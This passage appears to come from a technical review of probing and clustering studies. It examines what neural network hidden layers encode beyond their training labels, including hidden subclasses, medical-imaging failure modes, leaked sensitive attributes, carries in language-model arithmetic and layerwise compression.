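Early in training, images from the same original class drew together, so the activations formed ten clusters although there were only five labels. The paired classes moved together later. At epoch 350, long after the network had stopped making errors on the training set, airplanes were much closer to dogs, their paired class, than to the other classes, but they were still closest to other airplanes. The gap between airplanes and dogs remained in a run of 1,000 epochs.

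Yang and colleagues also did the reverse, splitting each of the ten classes at random into two to give 20 labels. The activations again formed ten clusters early on, and a trace of these remained at the end. The pictures therefore seem to determine the early arrangement, which the labels then modify.

To measure how much of the original classes survived, they used a test that combines clustering with a probe:

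1. Take the last-layer activations of the training images in one superclass and place them on a plane with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep near neighbours together.
2. Split the points on the plane into two clusters with k-means, which groups points around a chosen number of centres. Repeat both steps for the other superclasses.
3. Use the ten clusters as labels, and fit a linear probe to the full activations.
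4. Compare the probe's answers on the test images with the ten original classes, trying every way of matching clusters to classes and keeping the best.

The probe was more than 93 per cent accurate, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels.

The test was made easier by using the five broad labels and the fact that each superclass contained exactly two subclasses. Using the true classes to choose the best matching also helped, but only slightly, because two clusters can be matched with two classes in only two ways within each superclass. If the superclasses were always right but the clusters were random, the best matching would score only about 50 per cent. Clustering on t-SNE output is risky because t-SNE can create groups that are not in the data, but false groups would not have predicted the true classes of new images.

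Weaker collapse on test images does not explain the result either, because the clusters came from the training images, where collapse is strongest. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that a ResNet-18 collapsed on CIFAR-10's training images but not on its test images.

The result depends on the network. DenseNet, another image architecture, behaved like ResNet-18, but VGG, an older one, did not. VGG's paired classes moved closer together from the start, and it never separated them. Yang and colleagues could not explain why. Some learning rates and weight penalties also gave clearer subclasses than others.

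### Why separate clusters can form at all

Yang and colleagues proved that subclasses can separate in a much simpler network. The inputs come from four round clouds of points whose centres lie in perpendicular directions at the same distance τ from the origin. Clouds 1 and 2 have the label +1, and clouds 3 and 4 have the label −1. The network has one hidden layer, and its output is the sum of the hidden units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, z, and computes z³/3 when z is near zero.

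Let ζ be the overlap between a unit's weights and the centre of cloud 1, meaning the sum of their products. The slope of z³/3 is z², so each training step with step size η changes ζ by roughly

Δζ ≈ (1/8) η τ² ζ².

The change is always positive. An overlap that starts above zero grows faster and faster, while one that starts below zero rises towards zero. The same holds for cloud 2. Because the starting weights are random, about a quarter of the units start with a positive overlap with cloud 1 and a negative one with cloud 2. These units come to respond strongly to cloud 1 and hardly at all to cloud 2. Another quarter do the opposite, so the hidden layer separates the two clouds even though they have the same label.

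The units also learn the random noise in individual examples, but more slowly, because all the examples in a cloud push the weights in a shared direction, while the noise pushes them in a different direction for each example. By the theorem, two examples from cloud 1 will, with high probability, end up much closer together in the hidden layer than an example from cloud 1 and one from cloud 2.

This explains how subclasses can form but not how they survive collapse. The proof covers only a limited number of early training steps, while the units are still in the range where they compute z³/3. It also requires the clouds to be well separated and the inputs to have far more dimensions than there are examples. In simulations with a similar network, subclasses separated less when their centres were close together.

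### Related subclasses are much harder to recover

Yang and colleagues' merged dataset, Coarse CIFAR-10, is a favourable case because it combines classes with little in common, such as airplanes and dogs, while real superclasses usually contain similar things. Yang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100 and plotted the activations with t-SNE. Bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together but lay apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters were also mixed together. The subclasses separated much better when the researchers grouped the 100 classes at random instead.

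Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, studied this difference more systematically. They used BREEDS, a set of ImageNet classes arranged in a hierarchy according to what the objects look like. One version has 13 superclasses, such as "bird", "furniture" and "garment", with four subclasses each. Nguyen and Kornblith trained networks on the superclasses alone, then clustered the activations for new images within each superclass, without a 2D embedding. Their main score was adjusted mutual information, which is 0 when clusters match the true subclasses no better than chance and 1 when they match perfectly.

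With the natural hierarchy, this score was low in every layer, though not zero. Another score, purity, is the accuracy obtained by labelling each cluster with its most common subclass. With four equally common subclasses, the lowest possible purity is 0.25, and in the last hidden layer of a VGG network it was about 0.37. When Nguyen and Kornblith assigned the subclasses to superclasses at random, the clusters matched the subclasses much better, especially near the end of the network.

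They suggest that the network uses different features in the two cases. Birds share feathers, beaks and wings, so one set of features can identify all four kinds of bird. A random superclass might contain a bird, a chair, a coat and a truck, which share almost nothing that distinguishes them from objects in other superclasses, so the network must use separate features for each and combine them to identify the superclass. Their accuracy figures fit this explanation. A ResNet-50 identified 92.2 per cent of the natural superclasses but only 88.3 per cent of the random ones, and VGG fell from 86.3 to 76.5 per cent. Random superclasses could be harder for other reasons, so this is only indirect support.

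*The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) gives a formula that shows what broad labels leave out. The loss for training on subclasses splits into two parts:

L_fine = L_coarse + L_intra-class.

The first part of the loss penalises the wrong superclass, and the second penalises the wrong subclass within the right superclass. Training on broad labels removes the second part, so the loss neither rewards nor penalises separating subclasses. Any separation is a by-product of getting the superclass right. It is almost unavoidable when the superclasses are random, but a network can learn natural superclasses without it.

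### Clusters and probes measure different things

A layer can contain information about subclasses even when its clusters match them poorly. Nguyen and Kornblith also fitted linear probes for the subclasses at each layer. The probes' accuracy rose almost steadily with depth, while the clustering scores went up and down. The clusters matched the subclasses best at the first of the three fully connected layers in VGG and at the end of the network in ResNet-50. Vision transformers produced worse clusters than ResNets.

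A linear probe can separate subclasses that clustering misses. Suppose that a layer has 500 units, that each varies independently with a variance of 1 within a subclass, and that two subclasses differ only in one unit, where their averages are 4 apart. A linear probe that has found this unit is right about 98 per cent of the time. Clustering relies on the distances between examples, and the average squared distance is 1,000 for two examples from the same subclass and 1,016 for two from different subclasses. That difference of 16 is hard to detect because squared distances vary from pair to pair with a standard deviation of about 63. The probe can find the right unit because it is trained on subclass labels, while clustering has no labels and works only if the subclasses account for much of the variation in the layer.

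Clusters can also change from one network to the next. Nguyen and Kornblith trained the same architecture several times from different random starting weights. The clustering scores were almost identical, but images that shared a cluster in one network were often in different clusters in another. The main exception was the last few layers of networks trained on random superclasses, where the clusters also matched the true subclasses best. Someone who finds groups in a single network should therefore train another and check that the same images stay together.

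### Giving the network spare outputs

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2020), in *Subclass Distillation*, gave a network several logits for each class, one per subclass. The probability of a class is the sum of its subclasses' probabilities. Training compares only this sum with the label, so the network can divide the probability within a class in any way.

Without an auxiliary loss, the network often puts all the examples of a class in one subclass and leaves the others unused. Müller and colleagues therefore added a loss that pushes the logits of different examples apart, which spreads the examples over the subclasses.

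They first split CIFAR-10 into two groups of five classes and trained the network on the two group labels. With the best matching of outputs to classes, the network assigned 39.3 per cent of images to the correct original class without the auxiliary loss and 64.6 per cent with it. Guessing the class within the correct group would give 20 per cent. Most of the mistakes were among cats, birds and deer, which were in the same group. This fits the idea that similar subclasses share features.

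They repeated the experiment with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using one label for the digits 0 to 4 and another for 5 to 9. One of their plots shows that the outputs largely follow the ten digits, but they don't report how often. An unofficial replication, cybertronai's *MNIST-2x5 subclass distillation*, used a smaller network and a modified auxiliary loss. Over five runs it recovered 74 per cent of the digits on average, ranging from 67 to 83 per cent. cybertronai attributes a result above 95 per cent to the original paper, which does not contain that number.

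The method trains a small "student" network to imitate a large "teacher". On the two-label digit task, a student that learned from the labels alone had an error of 1.57 per cent. Imitating the teacher's two class probabilities reduced this to 1.23 per cent, and imitating its ten subclass probabilities reduced it to 0.93 per cent. Müller and colleagues also trained a student only on how the teacher divided the probability within each group, without showing it which group was right. Its error on the same task was just 2.06 per cent.

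The subclasses are therefore useful, but these experiments provide less evidence than Coarse CIFAR-10 about whether subclasses form when training doesn't encourage them, because the auxiliary loss rewards the network for dividing each class. The low score without that loss may only mean that some outputs went unused, and the layer below could still have separated the subclasses.

### Broad groups inside a network trained on fine labels

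Hidden layers can also contain unlabelled groups that are broader than the labelled classes. In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2020) examined ResNet152, a 152-layer network trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The training labels did not indicate which classes were animals and which were man-made objects.

They passed 90,000 images from 300 classes through the network and looked in each layer for density peaks, places where activations are packed more tightly than anywhere nearby. They estimated the density around each activation from the distances to its nearest neighbours, and merged two peaks if the dip between them was too shallow to be statistically reliable. The method works in the full activation space and needs neither labels nor a 2D embedding.

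| Layer | Density peaks |
|---|---|
| Input | Two large peaks, roughly light and dark images |
| 34 | One peak |
| 97 to 142 | Two large peaks, one mostly animals and one mostly man-made objects |
| After 142 | The large peaks break up, with groups such as birds, insects and ships on the way |
| Output | Peaks for individual classes |

The split between animals and objects was far from clean. Its adjusted Rand index, which measures how well two groupings agree (0 for chance, 1 for a perfect match), reached only 0.22. For the 300 classes, the index rose from 0 to 0.55 in the last few layers. In the output layer, the dips between peaks still reflected the hierarchy. When Doimo and colleagues joined the animal peaks, starting with those separated by the shallowest dips, the resulting tree separated mammals from other animals and put similar dog breeds next to each other.

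*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) suggests that a network trained on broad labels differs from ResNet152 stopped at the animal-and-object stage. The paper starts from AlexNet, an early ImageNet network trained on all 1,000 classes, and uses the main directions of variation in its activations to define four broad labels. It then trains a similar network from scratch on those labels. Along the two directions of greatest variation in each network, the four groups overlap in the original but occupy separate regions in the new one. The paper concludes that broad labels change how a layer is organised as well as how finely it divides the images. Two directions cannot show whether the original 1,000 classes can still be told apart in the rest of the layer.

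### Hidden subclasses in medical images

In medicine, a missing subclass label can hide a dangerous failure. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for unlabelled subgroups that may affect how well a system works.

A clear example is a network that looks for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Its overall AUC was 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. About 80 per cent of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients who were already being treated, rather than the untreated patients, who are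 in the most danger.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then checked whether clustering could have found the problem without the radiologist. They applied k-means to the network's activations for the pneumothorax images and compared clusters with high and low error rates. A drain appeared in 84 per cent of the images in the low-error cluster and 17 per cent of those in the high-error cluster. The activations had largely separated images with drains from images without them, even though the labels did not record drains.

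The same method failed to separate the subclasses in X-rays of bones and joints labelled "normal" or "abnormal". The network detected metal hardware (AUC 0.98) much better than degenerative joint disease (0.76), but hardware appeared in 29 per cent of the images in one cluster and 26 per cent in the other, and degenerative disease in 12 and 8 per cent.

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) argue in *No Subclass Left Behind* that if two subclasses had exactly the same distribution of activations, the readout would have to perform equally well on both. A gap in accuracy therefore proves that the subclasses are separable to some degree. The argument is sound, but the bone X-rays show that the separation may be too slight for k-means to find. A gap is also not necessary for separation, since Yang and colleagues stress that their subclasses separated without any difference in accuracy.

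Sohoni and colleagues built a method called GEORGE on this idea. It trains a network on the broad labels, reduces the last-layer activations of each superclass with UMAP, a method related to t-SNE, and clusters the result. Standard clustering often missed small groups, so GEORGE looks for extra clusters and filters out the doubtful ones. It then trains a second network to minimise the average loss of whichever cluster is doing worst:

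minimise max over clusters c of (1/n_c) Σ loss(x), summed over the n_c examples in c.

Ordinary training minimises the average over all examples, and can do well while failing a rare group.

The clusters contained most members of the difficult subclasses but often included many other images. In the table, precision is the share of the cluster that belongs to the subclass, and recall is the share of the subclass that is in the cluster. At least one cluster reached the precision and recall in the table in 70 to 100 per cent of training runs, depending on the subclass.

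| Labels used in training | Hidden subclass | Share of its superclass | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit below 5, or 5 and above | The digit 8, made rare on purpose | 1.2% | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Land bird or water bird | Water birds photographed on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Blond or not blond | Blond men | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Benign or malignant skin lesion | Benign lesions that needed a biopsy | 23% | 0.77 | 0.92 |

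Training with even rough clusters raised accuracy on the worst subclass from 63.3 to 76.2 per cent for the birds and from 40.3 to 53.7 per cent for hair colour. With the true subclass labels, the same training reached 89.3 per cent for hair colour. When Sohoni and colleagues instead clustered the activations of a general-purpose image network, precision for blond men rose to 0.93 and worst-subclass accuracy to 87.3 per cent. Blond men were therefore easy to distinguish in the photographs, but the distinction was not prominent in the activations of the network trained on hair colour. On the other datasets, the general-purpose network did worse.

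For skin lesions, the second round of training brought no real improvement, but the clusters still exposed two groups without any labels for them, benign images with a brightly coloured patch and lesions that needed a biopsy. Almost half of the benign images contained a patch, which made them very easy to classify. The network's AUC was 0.957 overall, 0.922 without the patched images, and 0.875 on the lesions that needed a biopsy.

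Clustering may miss other problems. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that training encourages networks to ignore variations that do not matter for the label, such as small differences in how a machine took the image. These differences can still cause errors, but clusters in the last layer will not reveal them if the network has mostly removed them from that layer. Hospital records are not a reliable substitute for clustering, because the groups on which a system fails do not always match the information developers have about patients (*Beyond Metadata*, 2026).

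## Attributes the task does not ask for

A subclass falls under a single label, as dogs fall under "animal", but many other properties occur under more than one label. An animal or a vehicle may be on the left or right of the picture, red or brown, close or far away, and none of this determines the correct label. Probes can still often recover such properties from a network's hidden layers. Such a property may be left over from the input, learned because it helps with the task, or computed as a step towards the answer. A probe's accuracy does not show which of these happened, so the controls matter more than the accuracy.

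### Shape, texture and colour

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made two sets of images and controlled every property in them. The Navon images, named after the psychologist David Navon, each show a large letter made of small copies of a different letter, such as an H made of Ts. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture. The set has 3,250 images, with every pair of different letters at five positions and each letter rotated by up to 45 degrees. The Trifeature images each show one of ten shapes, filled with one of ten textures, in one of ten colours. All combinations are equally common, so the shape cannot be used to predict the colour.

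Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to classify images by a single property, such as shape or texture, and then fitted linear probes for all the properties. Each Navon image shows a large letter made of small copies of another letter. Probes on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet identified each letter more than 60 per cent of the time, against 4.3 per cent for guessing. In the Trifeature images, which vary in shape, texture and colour, probes identified colour perfectly before training, shape less accurately, and texture least accurately.

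Training made the target property easier to read wherever there was room for improvement. It made the other properties harder to read than in the untrained network, though they stayed above chance. These other properties are clearly best described as left over from the input, because they were present before training and training removed part of them.

The choice of network version may have exaggerated this loss. From each training run, Hermann and Lampinen kept the version that did best on images whose other properties had values absent from training. A colour classifier, for example, was tested on new shapes, which favours versions that ignore shape.

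The non-target properties also faded with depth, but so did every property in the untrained AlexNet. AlexNet's last convolutional layer outputs 9,216 numbers. Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed the next two layers to 95 units each for the Navon images and 29 each for the Trifeature images, because their tasks had so few classes. Reducing the activation to so few numbers would lose information even without training. They left the effect of layer width for later work.

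Training can also make a property harder to read when that property is useful. In some Trifeature sets, where shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, AlexNet favoured colour, and shape became harder to read from two of its layers than before training. When shape and texture both predicted the label, it favoured shape. In each case the favoured property was the one that was easier to read before training. If a second property predicted the label only some of the time, training generally left it as easy to read as before or made it harder to read. It became slightly easier to read only when it matched the label in 90 per cent of images.

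### A property that cannot be left over

Colour is easy to read from an image, so a layer can retain it even if the network does nothing to preserve it. A property defined by exclusive or (XOR) is harder to read, because no weighted sum of the inputs computes it. Hermann and Lampinen tested both kinds of property using lists of 32 zeros and ones instead of images. The first half of each list contained an easy property that a weighted sum could read, and the second half contained a hard one that required XOR. The hard property matched the label 90 per cent of the time, while they varied how often the easy one matched it from 50 to 100 per cent.

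Before training, a probe on the last hidden layer could identify the easy property about 75 per cent of the time and the hard one no better than chance. After training, probes could still recover the easy property fairly well, even when it was useless for predicting the label. They could reliably recover the hard property only when the network was using it to choose its output. Probes with a hidden layer did little better at finding it. The combination of input values was lost, but a probe could still recover a single value about 80 per cent of the time.

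The harder a property is to extract from the input, the less likely it is to remain in the hidden layers when the task does not require it. Difficulty also affected what the network learned. It relied more on an easy property that was only 80 per cent reliable than on a hard one that would have been right more often.

### Position, size and pose

In 2016, neuroscientists had reported what looks like the opposite pattern. They recorded from the visual cortex of macaques looking at pictures of 64 objects in eight categories. The objects varied in position, size and angle, and appeared on unrelated photographic backgrounds. The neuroscientists called these varying properties "category-orthogonal" because they are independent of what the object is. All of them were easier to decode from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, than from earlier stages. In an artificial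 network trained only to categorise photographs, they were likewise all easiest to decode from the top hidden layer.

Differences between the images may explain part of the conflict. On a plain background, an object's position is close to a weighted average of the bright pixels' positions. When the background is cluttered, the network first has to separate the object from its surroundings, so position can become more linearly usable across the layers. Hermann and Lampinen's images had plain backgrounds and properties that were easy to read from the start, which left later layers with less to add.

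Another possible explanation is that networks learn about a property when it varies in their training images. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, tested this with computer-generated pictures. Each picture showed an object from one of 117 categories at a random position and angle, against a random background. They trained networks to estimate one property, such as the object's distance, and fitted linear probes to predict another, such as its category. They compared these networks with others trained on pictures in which the second property varied less, for instance because all the objects belonged to one category.

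Variation could have taught the networks either to represent the second property or to ignore it. In the middle layers, it almost always made the property easier to read. The exception was in networks trained to name the category, where more variation in position made position easier to read in the middle layers but harder to read in the last two. One of these two layers averages over all positions in the image, which discards most information about location. But the comparison networks had the same layer, so the averaging cannot explain why extra variation made position harder to read.

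This resolves some of the conflict, because Hermann and Lampinen examined only the upper layers, where they would have seen the fall and missed any earlier rise. Variation in the training images cannot be the whole explanation, because Hermann and Lampinen's non-target properties also varied freely and training still suppressed them. The two results are compatible because they use different baselines. Xie and colleagues mainly compared two trained networks, and a property can be easier to read in one than in the other even if it is harder to read in both than in an untrained network. Another possible and simpler cause of their result is that a network trained on a single category may perform poorly on objects that were not in its training data.

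Comparisons of whole layers fit this division between middle and late layers. Xie and colleagues found that networks trained on different properties had very similar early and middle layers, often as similar as those of two networks trained on the same property from different random starts. The networks diverged in the last few layers. Hermann and Lampinen found that, in the upper layers they compared, a network trained on one property resembled an untrained network more than it resembled a network trained on another property.

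Other comparisons between brains and networks instead measure how far a property explains which pictures produce similar activity. *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that shape explained less of this similarity at later stages of the human visual pathway, falling from 18 to 10 per cent, while category rose from −6 to 40 per cent. A property can explain less of this similarity and still be easy for a probe to find, as with the subclasses that probes found and clustering missed. Networks can also differ from the brain. *Limits to visual representational correspondence* reports a test of 14 image networks in which an object's representation became less stable at higher layers under changes such as a new viewing condition, whereas in human visual areas it became more stable.

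### Identity in a gender classifier

Song and Shmatikov call it "overlearning" when a network learns to recognise sensitive attributes that its task does not require. They trained networks on several simple tasks and then tried to infer another attribute from the last hidden layer. The table shows four of their results as percentages.

| Training task | Task accuracy | Attribute inferred | Accuracy | Guessing |
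|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a face | 98.77 | Which of 500 people | 33.65 | 1.42 |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | 91.41 | Which of 365 scene types | 31.03 | 1.37 |
| Gender of a face (second dataset) | 90.38 | Race | 62.18 | 42.52 |
| Score given in a review | 57.81 | Which of 137 authors | 33.09 | 15.88 |

The last hidden layer of the image networks had only 64 units, so picking the right person out of 500 from it a third of the time is a serious leak. The guessing rate for scenes looks too high, if anything, because with 200 pictures of each of the 365 types, always naming one type should be right about 0.3 per cent of the time.

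Song and Shmatikov's probe was a neural network with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units. A nonlinear probe suits a privacy test, but the results do not show whether a linear probe could decode the attributes.

They describe the attributes as neither finer versions of the training labels nor correlated with them. That is true of race and gender, but it can't be true of identity and scene type, the attributes in the first two rows. Each person in the face dataset has one gender, and a scene type such as "kitchen" is nearly always indoors. Identity and scene type are therefore closer to the subclasses a network can separate within a broad label. However, knowing a person's gender only halves the list of candidates. That would roughly double the rate of correct guesses and leave most of the 33.65 per cent unexplained.

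The inference test had no untrained baseline and no probe on the raw images, so it shows that the attributes leak but not that the networks learned them. In the scene experiment, the network's convolutional layers had also already been trained on ImageNet, so the features that distinguish a kitchen from a corridor could have come from that training rather than from the indoor-or-outdoor task.

Another of their experiments provides part of the missing control. They kept the trained convolutional layers, added new layers on top, and trained the result to predict the sensitive attribute from 2 to 10 per cent as many examples. They compared this with a network trained from scratch on the same examples. For identity, starting from the gender classifier raised accuracy by 7 to 15 percentage points. Both networks were given the same images, so the gain suggests that training on gender produced features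 useful for recognising people. For race, the gain was 0.3 to 4.7 points. Starting from a network trained on medical records gave no clear gain in predicting the patient's age. But the comparison measures how well a network learns a new task, so it does not show how much of the original 33.65 per cent came from learning.

If a task needs the same features as an attribute, removing the attribute should lower accuracy on the task. Song and Shmatikov's attempts to remove attributes during training lowered task accuracy by between 0.2 points, for gender in the second face dataset, and 48 points, for recognising people in photo albums. When the task was to tell indoor from outdoor scenes, one method cut the accuracy of inferring scene type to 2.29 per cent while lowering task accuracy by only 1.6 points. The task evidently required little information about scene type in the network's last hidden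 layer, although earlier layers may still have distinguished scene types as an intermediate step.

### Race in chest X-ray classifiers

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* showed that neural networks can learn to recognise a patient's self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, which expert radiologists are not known to be able to do. It also reported that race could be predicted from the features of a network trained only to detect disease, and warned that such networks might use race in their diagnoses.

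Glocker, Jones and colleagues re-examined this finding in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023). They trained a network with 1,024 units in its last hidden layer to detect 14 conditions in chest X-rays, then fitted a linear probe for race to that layer. They fitted the same kind of probe to three other networks of the same architecture: one trained to detect disease using only White patients' X-rays, one trained to classify ordinary photographs from ImageNet, and one with random weights. The table gives the AUC for telling each racial group from the other two.

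| What the frozen network had learned | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, from all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, from White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Objects in ordinary photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A probe can recover much of the information about race even from a network with random weights, so that much comes from the X-ray rather than from training. Training on disease adds between 0.05 and 0.11 to the probe's score. Training on photographs adds about the same amount, although that network never saw an X-ray and so cannot have learned anything about race from one. General visual features are therefore enough to explain the result. The disease network may still have learned something specific to race, but the probe provides no evidence of it. Glocker and colleagues found the same pattern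 in a second large collection of X-rays and with a different architecture.

A network trained on race, sex and disease together had an average AUC for race about 0.17 higher than the probe's, and it detected disease about as well as the disease network. The X-rays therefore contain far more information about race than the disease network made linearly readable. Race also did not stand out along the four directions in which the disease network's activations varied most, but it was clearly visible along two of the corresponding directions in the network trained on all three tasks.

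The gender classifiers that Song and Shmatikov trained on faces of a single race revealed race with an accuracy of 61 to 62 per cent, almost the same as those trained on all races. General visual features may well explain this result too, but nobody can tell without the corresponding baselines.

Whether a disease classifier uses race is a separate question, since a readout can ignore a property that a probe finds easily.

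### Carries in addition

The third possibility, that a network computes a property on the way to its answer, is easiest to study when people know what the steps could be. In long addition, the obvious intermediate step is the carry. Adding 47 and 85 starts with 7 + 5 = 12, so 2 goes in the units column and 1 carries to the tens. The answer, 132, does not show this carry separately.

A language model is a classifier whose classes are the pieces of text, or tokens, that could come next. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, studied LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer model that gets 99.7 per cent of three-digit additions right. Yan prompted it to add two numbers and fitted linear probes at every layer to the activation at the last position of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first token of the answer.

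| Property | When a probe could read it |
|---|---|
| Whether there is a carry in the units, tens or hundreds column | Rises from about layer 14, near 100% by layer 19 |
| Which of ten consecutive sums, such as 500 to 509, is correct | Rises sharply around layer 16, near 100% from layer 19 |
| Each digit of a three-digit answer | High after about layer 28 |

When Yan applied the model's own readout to the intermediate layers, the correct answer first became the top prediction between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 30. The carries were therefore readable well before the answer. They then became somewhat harder to read, as one would expect of an intermediate result the model no longer uses. Yan interprets this sequence as a sign that the model calculates sums instead of recalling memorised ones, but acknowledges that probes only show correlations.

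The order is suggestive, but the carry probe is weaker evidence than it looks. The units column produces a carry when the two units digits add up to at least 10. The tens column produces one when the last two digits of each number, read as two-digit numbers, add up to at least 100. Both conditions depend on whether a weighted sum of the digits reaches a threshold, which is what a linear probe computes. If the digits of both numbers are linearly readable at the last position, a probe can find the carry even if the model never computes it. The rise from layer 14 might then show only that the two numbers had reached that position.

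The same problem affects the probe for the sum. If s is the sum minus 500, a linear classifier can give each candidate k from 0 to 9 the score k·s − k²/2, which is highest for the k closest to s. The classifier needs only a precise weighted sum of the original digits to compute these scores.

The digits of an unrestricted answer are harder to probe for because they wrap round. When a sum goes from 139 to 140, its units digit falls from 9 to 0. That digit is odd only when exactly one of the two original numbers is odd. This is an exclusive or, so no weighted sum of the two numbers' parities will give it. The digit probes are therefore better evidence that the model has done some calculation. But they succeed only late in the network, when they are reading parts of the answer the model is about to produce, so they are less useful for finding hidden steps.

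The digit probes might also have succeeded late because they had too few training examples. Yan trained each on 800 problems, while the probe for ten consecutive sums had 3,200. The activation has 4,096 numbers, so a probe can fit 800 examples perfectly without finding a real pattern. The carry probes also worked with 800 examples, but they had to choose between only two answers. An experiment that gave every probe the same number of examples, and included a probe for the original digits, would show more clearly when the model starts to add.

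### Subgroups in networks trained on group operations

Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, looked for structure that might help with a mathematical task but is not mentioned in it. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members to get a member of the set, subject to a few conditions. One example is the whole numbers from 0 to 99, with addition that starts again at 0 after 99. Another is the 120 ways of reordering five objects, combined by doing one after the other. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, with the same rule. The even numbers form a subgroup of the first example, and the 60 reorderings that take an even number of swaps form a subgroup of the second.

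Kvinge and colleagues trained small networks only to give the result of combining two members of a group. They then fitted linear probes to predict whether both inputs belonged to a chosen subgroup. As a control, they fitted the same probes for a random set of members the same size as the subgroup.

The control matters because of how the networks receive their inputs. The simpler type has one input unit for each possible first member and one for each possible second member. A weighted sum of these units can count how many of the two members belong to any chosen set, so a probe on the input succeeds for random sets as well as for subgroups. Any trace of the property in later layers is then entirely left over from the input, and those layers can only make it harder to read.

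The other type, a transformer, receives the two members and an equals sign as three separate tokens and gives its answer at the equals sign. At the input, the activation for the equals sign is the same for every problem, so a probe there can only guess until the network has moved information about the two members to that position. If the network only copied their identities, a probe could read random sets as easily as subgroups.

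In both types, probes generally did much better on subgroups than on random sets, especially in later layers. This held for several groups, including the reorderings of five objects and the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon. Neither leftover nor copied identities would explain this advantage, which suggests that training produced something related to the subgroup. Some methods of calculation would do this naturally. For example, a network could add numbers up to 99 by tracking their remainders after division by 4 and by 25, and a number's remainder after division by 4 determines whether it is even.

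However, the random sets do not control for information about the answer. Two even inputs always have an even sum, while two-thirds of all other pairs have an odd sum. In a balanced test, a probe that used only whether the answer was even would therefore be right five times out of six. The answer would help much less, if at all, with a random set. Some of the advantage in later layers could come from the network representing its own answer, and a fairer control would compare only pairs with the same answer.

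The results also varied widely between training runs. Some networks combined members accurately while the subgroup probe did little better than guessing, so a network can solve the task without making the subgroup linearly readable. In transformers trained on reorderings of five objects, probes detected the subgroup when the network had taken more than 100 passes through the data to learn the task, but not when it had taken 20 to 50. Kvinge and colleagues suggest that the slower networks found a cleaner solution.

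## Where along the network a probe reads best

A probe for the training label usually does best at or near the last hidden layer, as it did in the ResNet-50 that Alain and Bengio studied. Probes for other labels often do best earlier and then decline. The carries in Yan's language model became harder to read as the answer formed, and the non-target properties that Hermann and Lampinen studied became harder to decode towards the top of AlexNet. This seems to happen mainly because late layers compress information that isn't needed to predict the training label. The amount of compression varies a great deal between networks, and so does the benefit of probing an earlier layer.

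### Classes shrink layer by layer

In trained classifiers, the spread within each class usually decreases from layer to layer relative to the spread between classes, ending in neural collapse at the last hidden layer. Researchers call this gradual decrease intermediate neural collapse.

*Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a simplified classifier with only linear layers, the within-class spread shrinks by a roughly constant factor at each layer, while the separation between classes grows by a roughly constant amount. The proof assumes, among other things, that the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another. Experiments with ordinary nonlinear networks showed a similar pattern.

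A linear layer can compress its input in a way that keeps the training label readable but makes other properties harder to read. If the layer computes h′ = Mh, a probe with weights W on h′ gives the same scores as a probe with weights WM on h. For any label, the best linear probe on h is therefore at least as good as the best one on h′. A probe trained on limited examples may still predict the training label slightly better from h′, because compression removes variation that the probe could otherwise overfit.

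Wang and colleagues also trained a network with three ReLU layers followed by four linear ones on CIFAR-10. Probes on the early layers could already separate the training images almost perfectly. The linear layers then compressed the activations into fewer dimensions, much as the later layers did in a comparison network with ReLUs throughout. A linear map may therefore be able to do most of what the late layers of an ordinary classifier do.

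A property can shrink greatly without disappearing, but it then becomes hard for a regularised probe to read. Suppose the difference between animals and vehicles gives every unit a variance of 1, and the difference between dogs and cats adds a variance of 0.001. Standardising divides each unit by about 1, so the dog-cat difference stays small. To use it, the probe needs weights about 30 times larger than if the two differences were the same size, which makes the penalty on squared weights about 1,000 times larger. Standardising solves the problem only if some units encode only the dog-cat difference.

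### The tunnel effect

In *The Tunnel Effect* (2023), Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues argue that a large enough classifier splits into two parts. The first part, the extractor, makes the training classes linearly separable. The rest, the tunnel, compresses the activations and adds little accuracy. They place the start of the tunnel where a probe for the training label reaches 95 per cent of the network's final accuracy.

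| Network | Layers | Training set | Start of the tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 13 | CIFAR-10 | Layer 4 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CIFAR-10 | Layer 7 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CIFAR-100 | Layer 8 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CIFAR-10 | Layer 20 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CIFAR-100 | Layer 29 |

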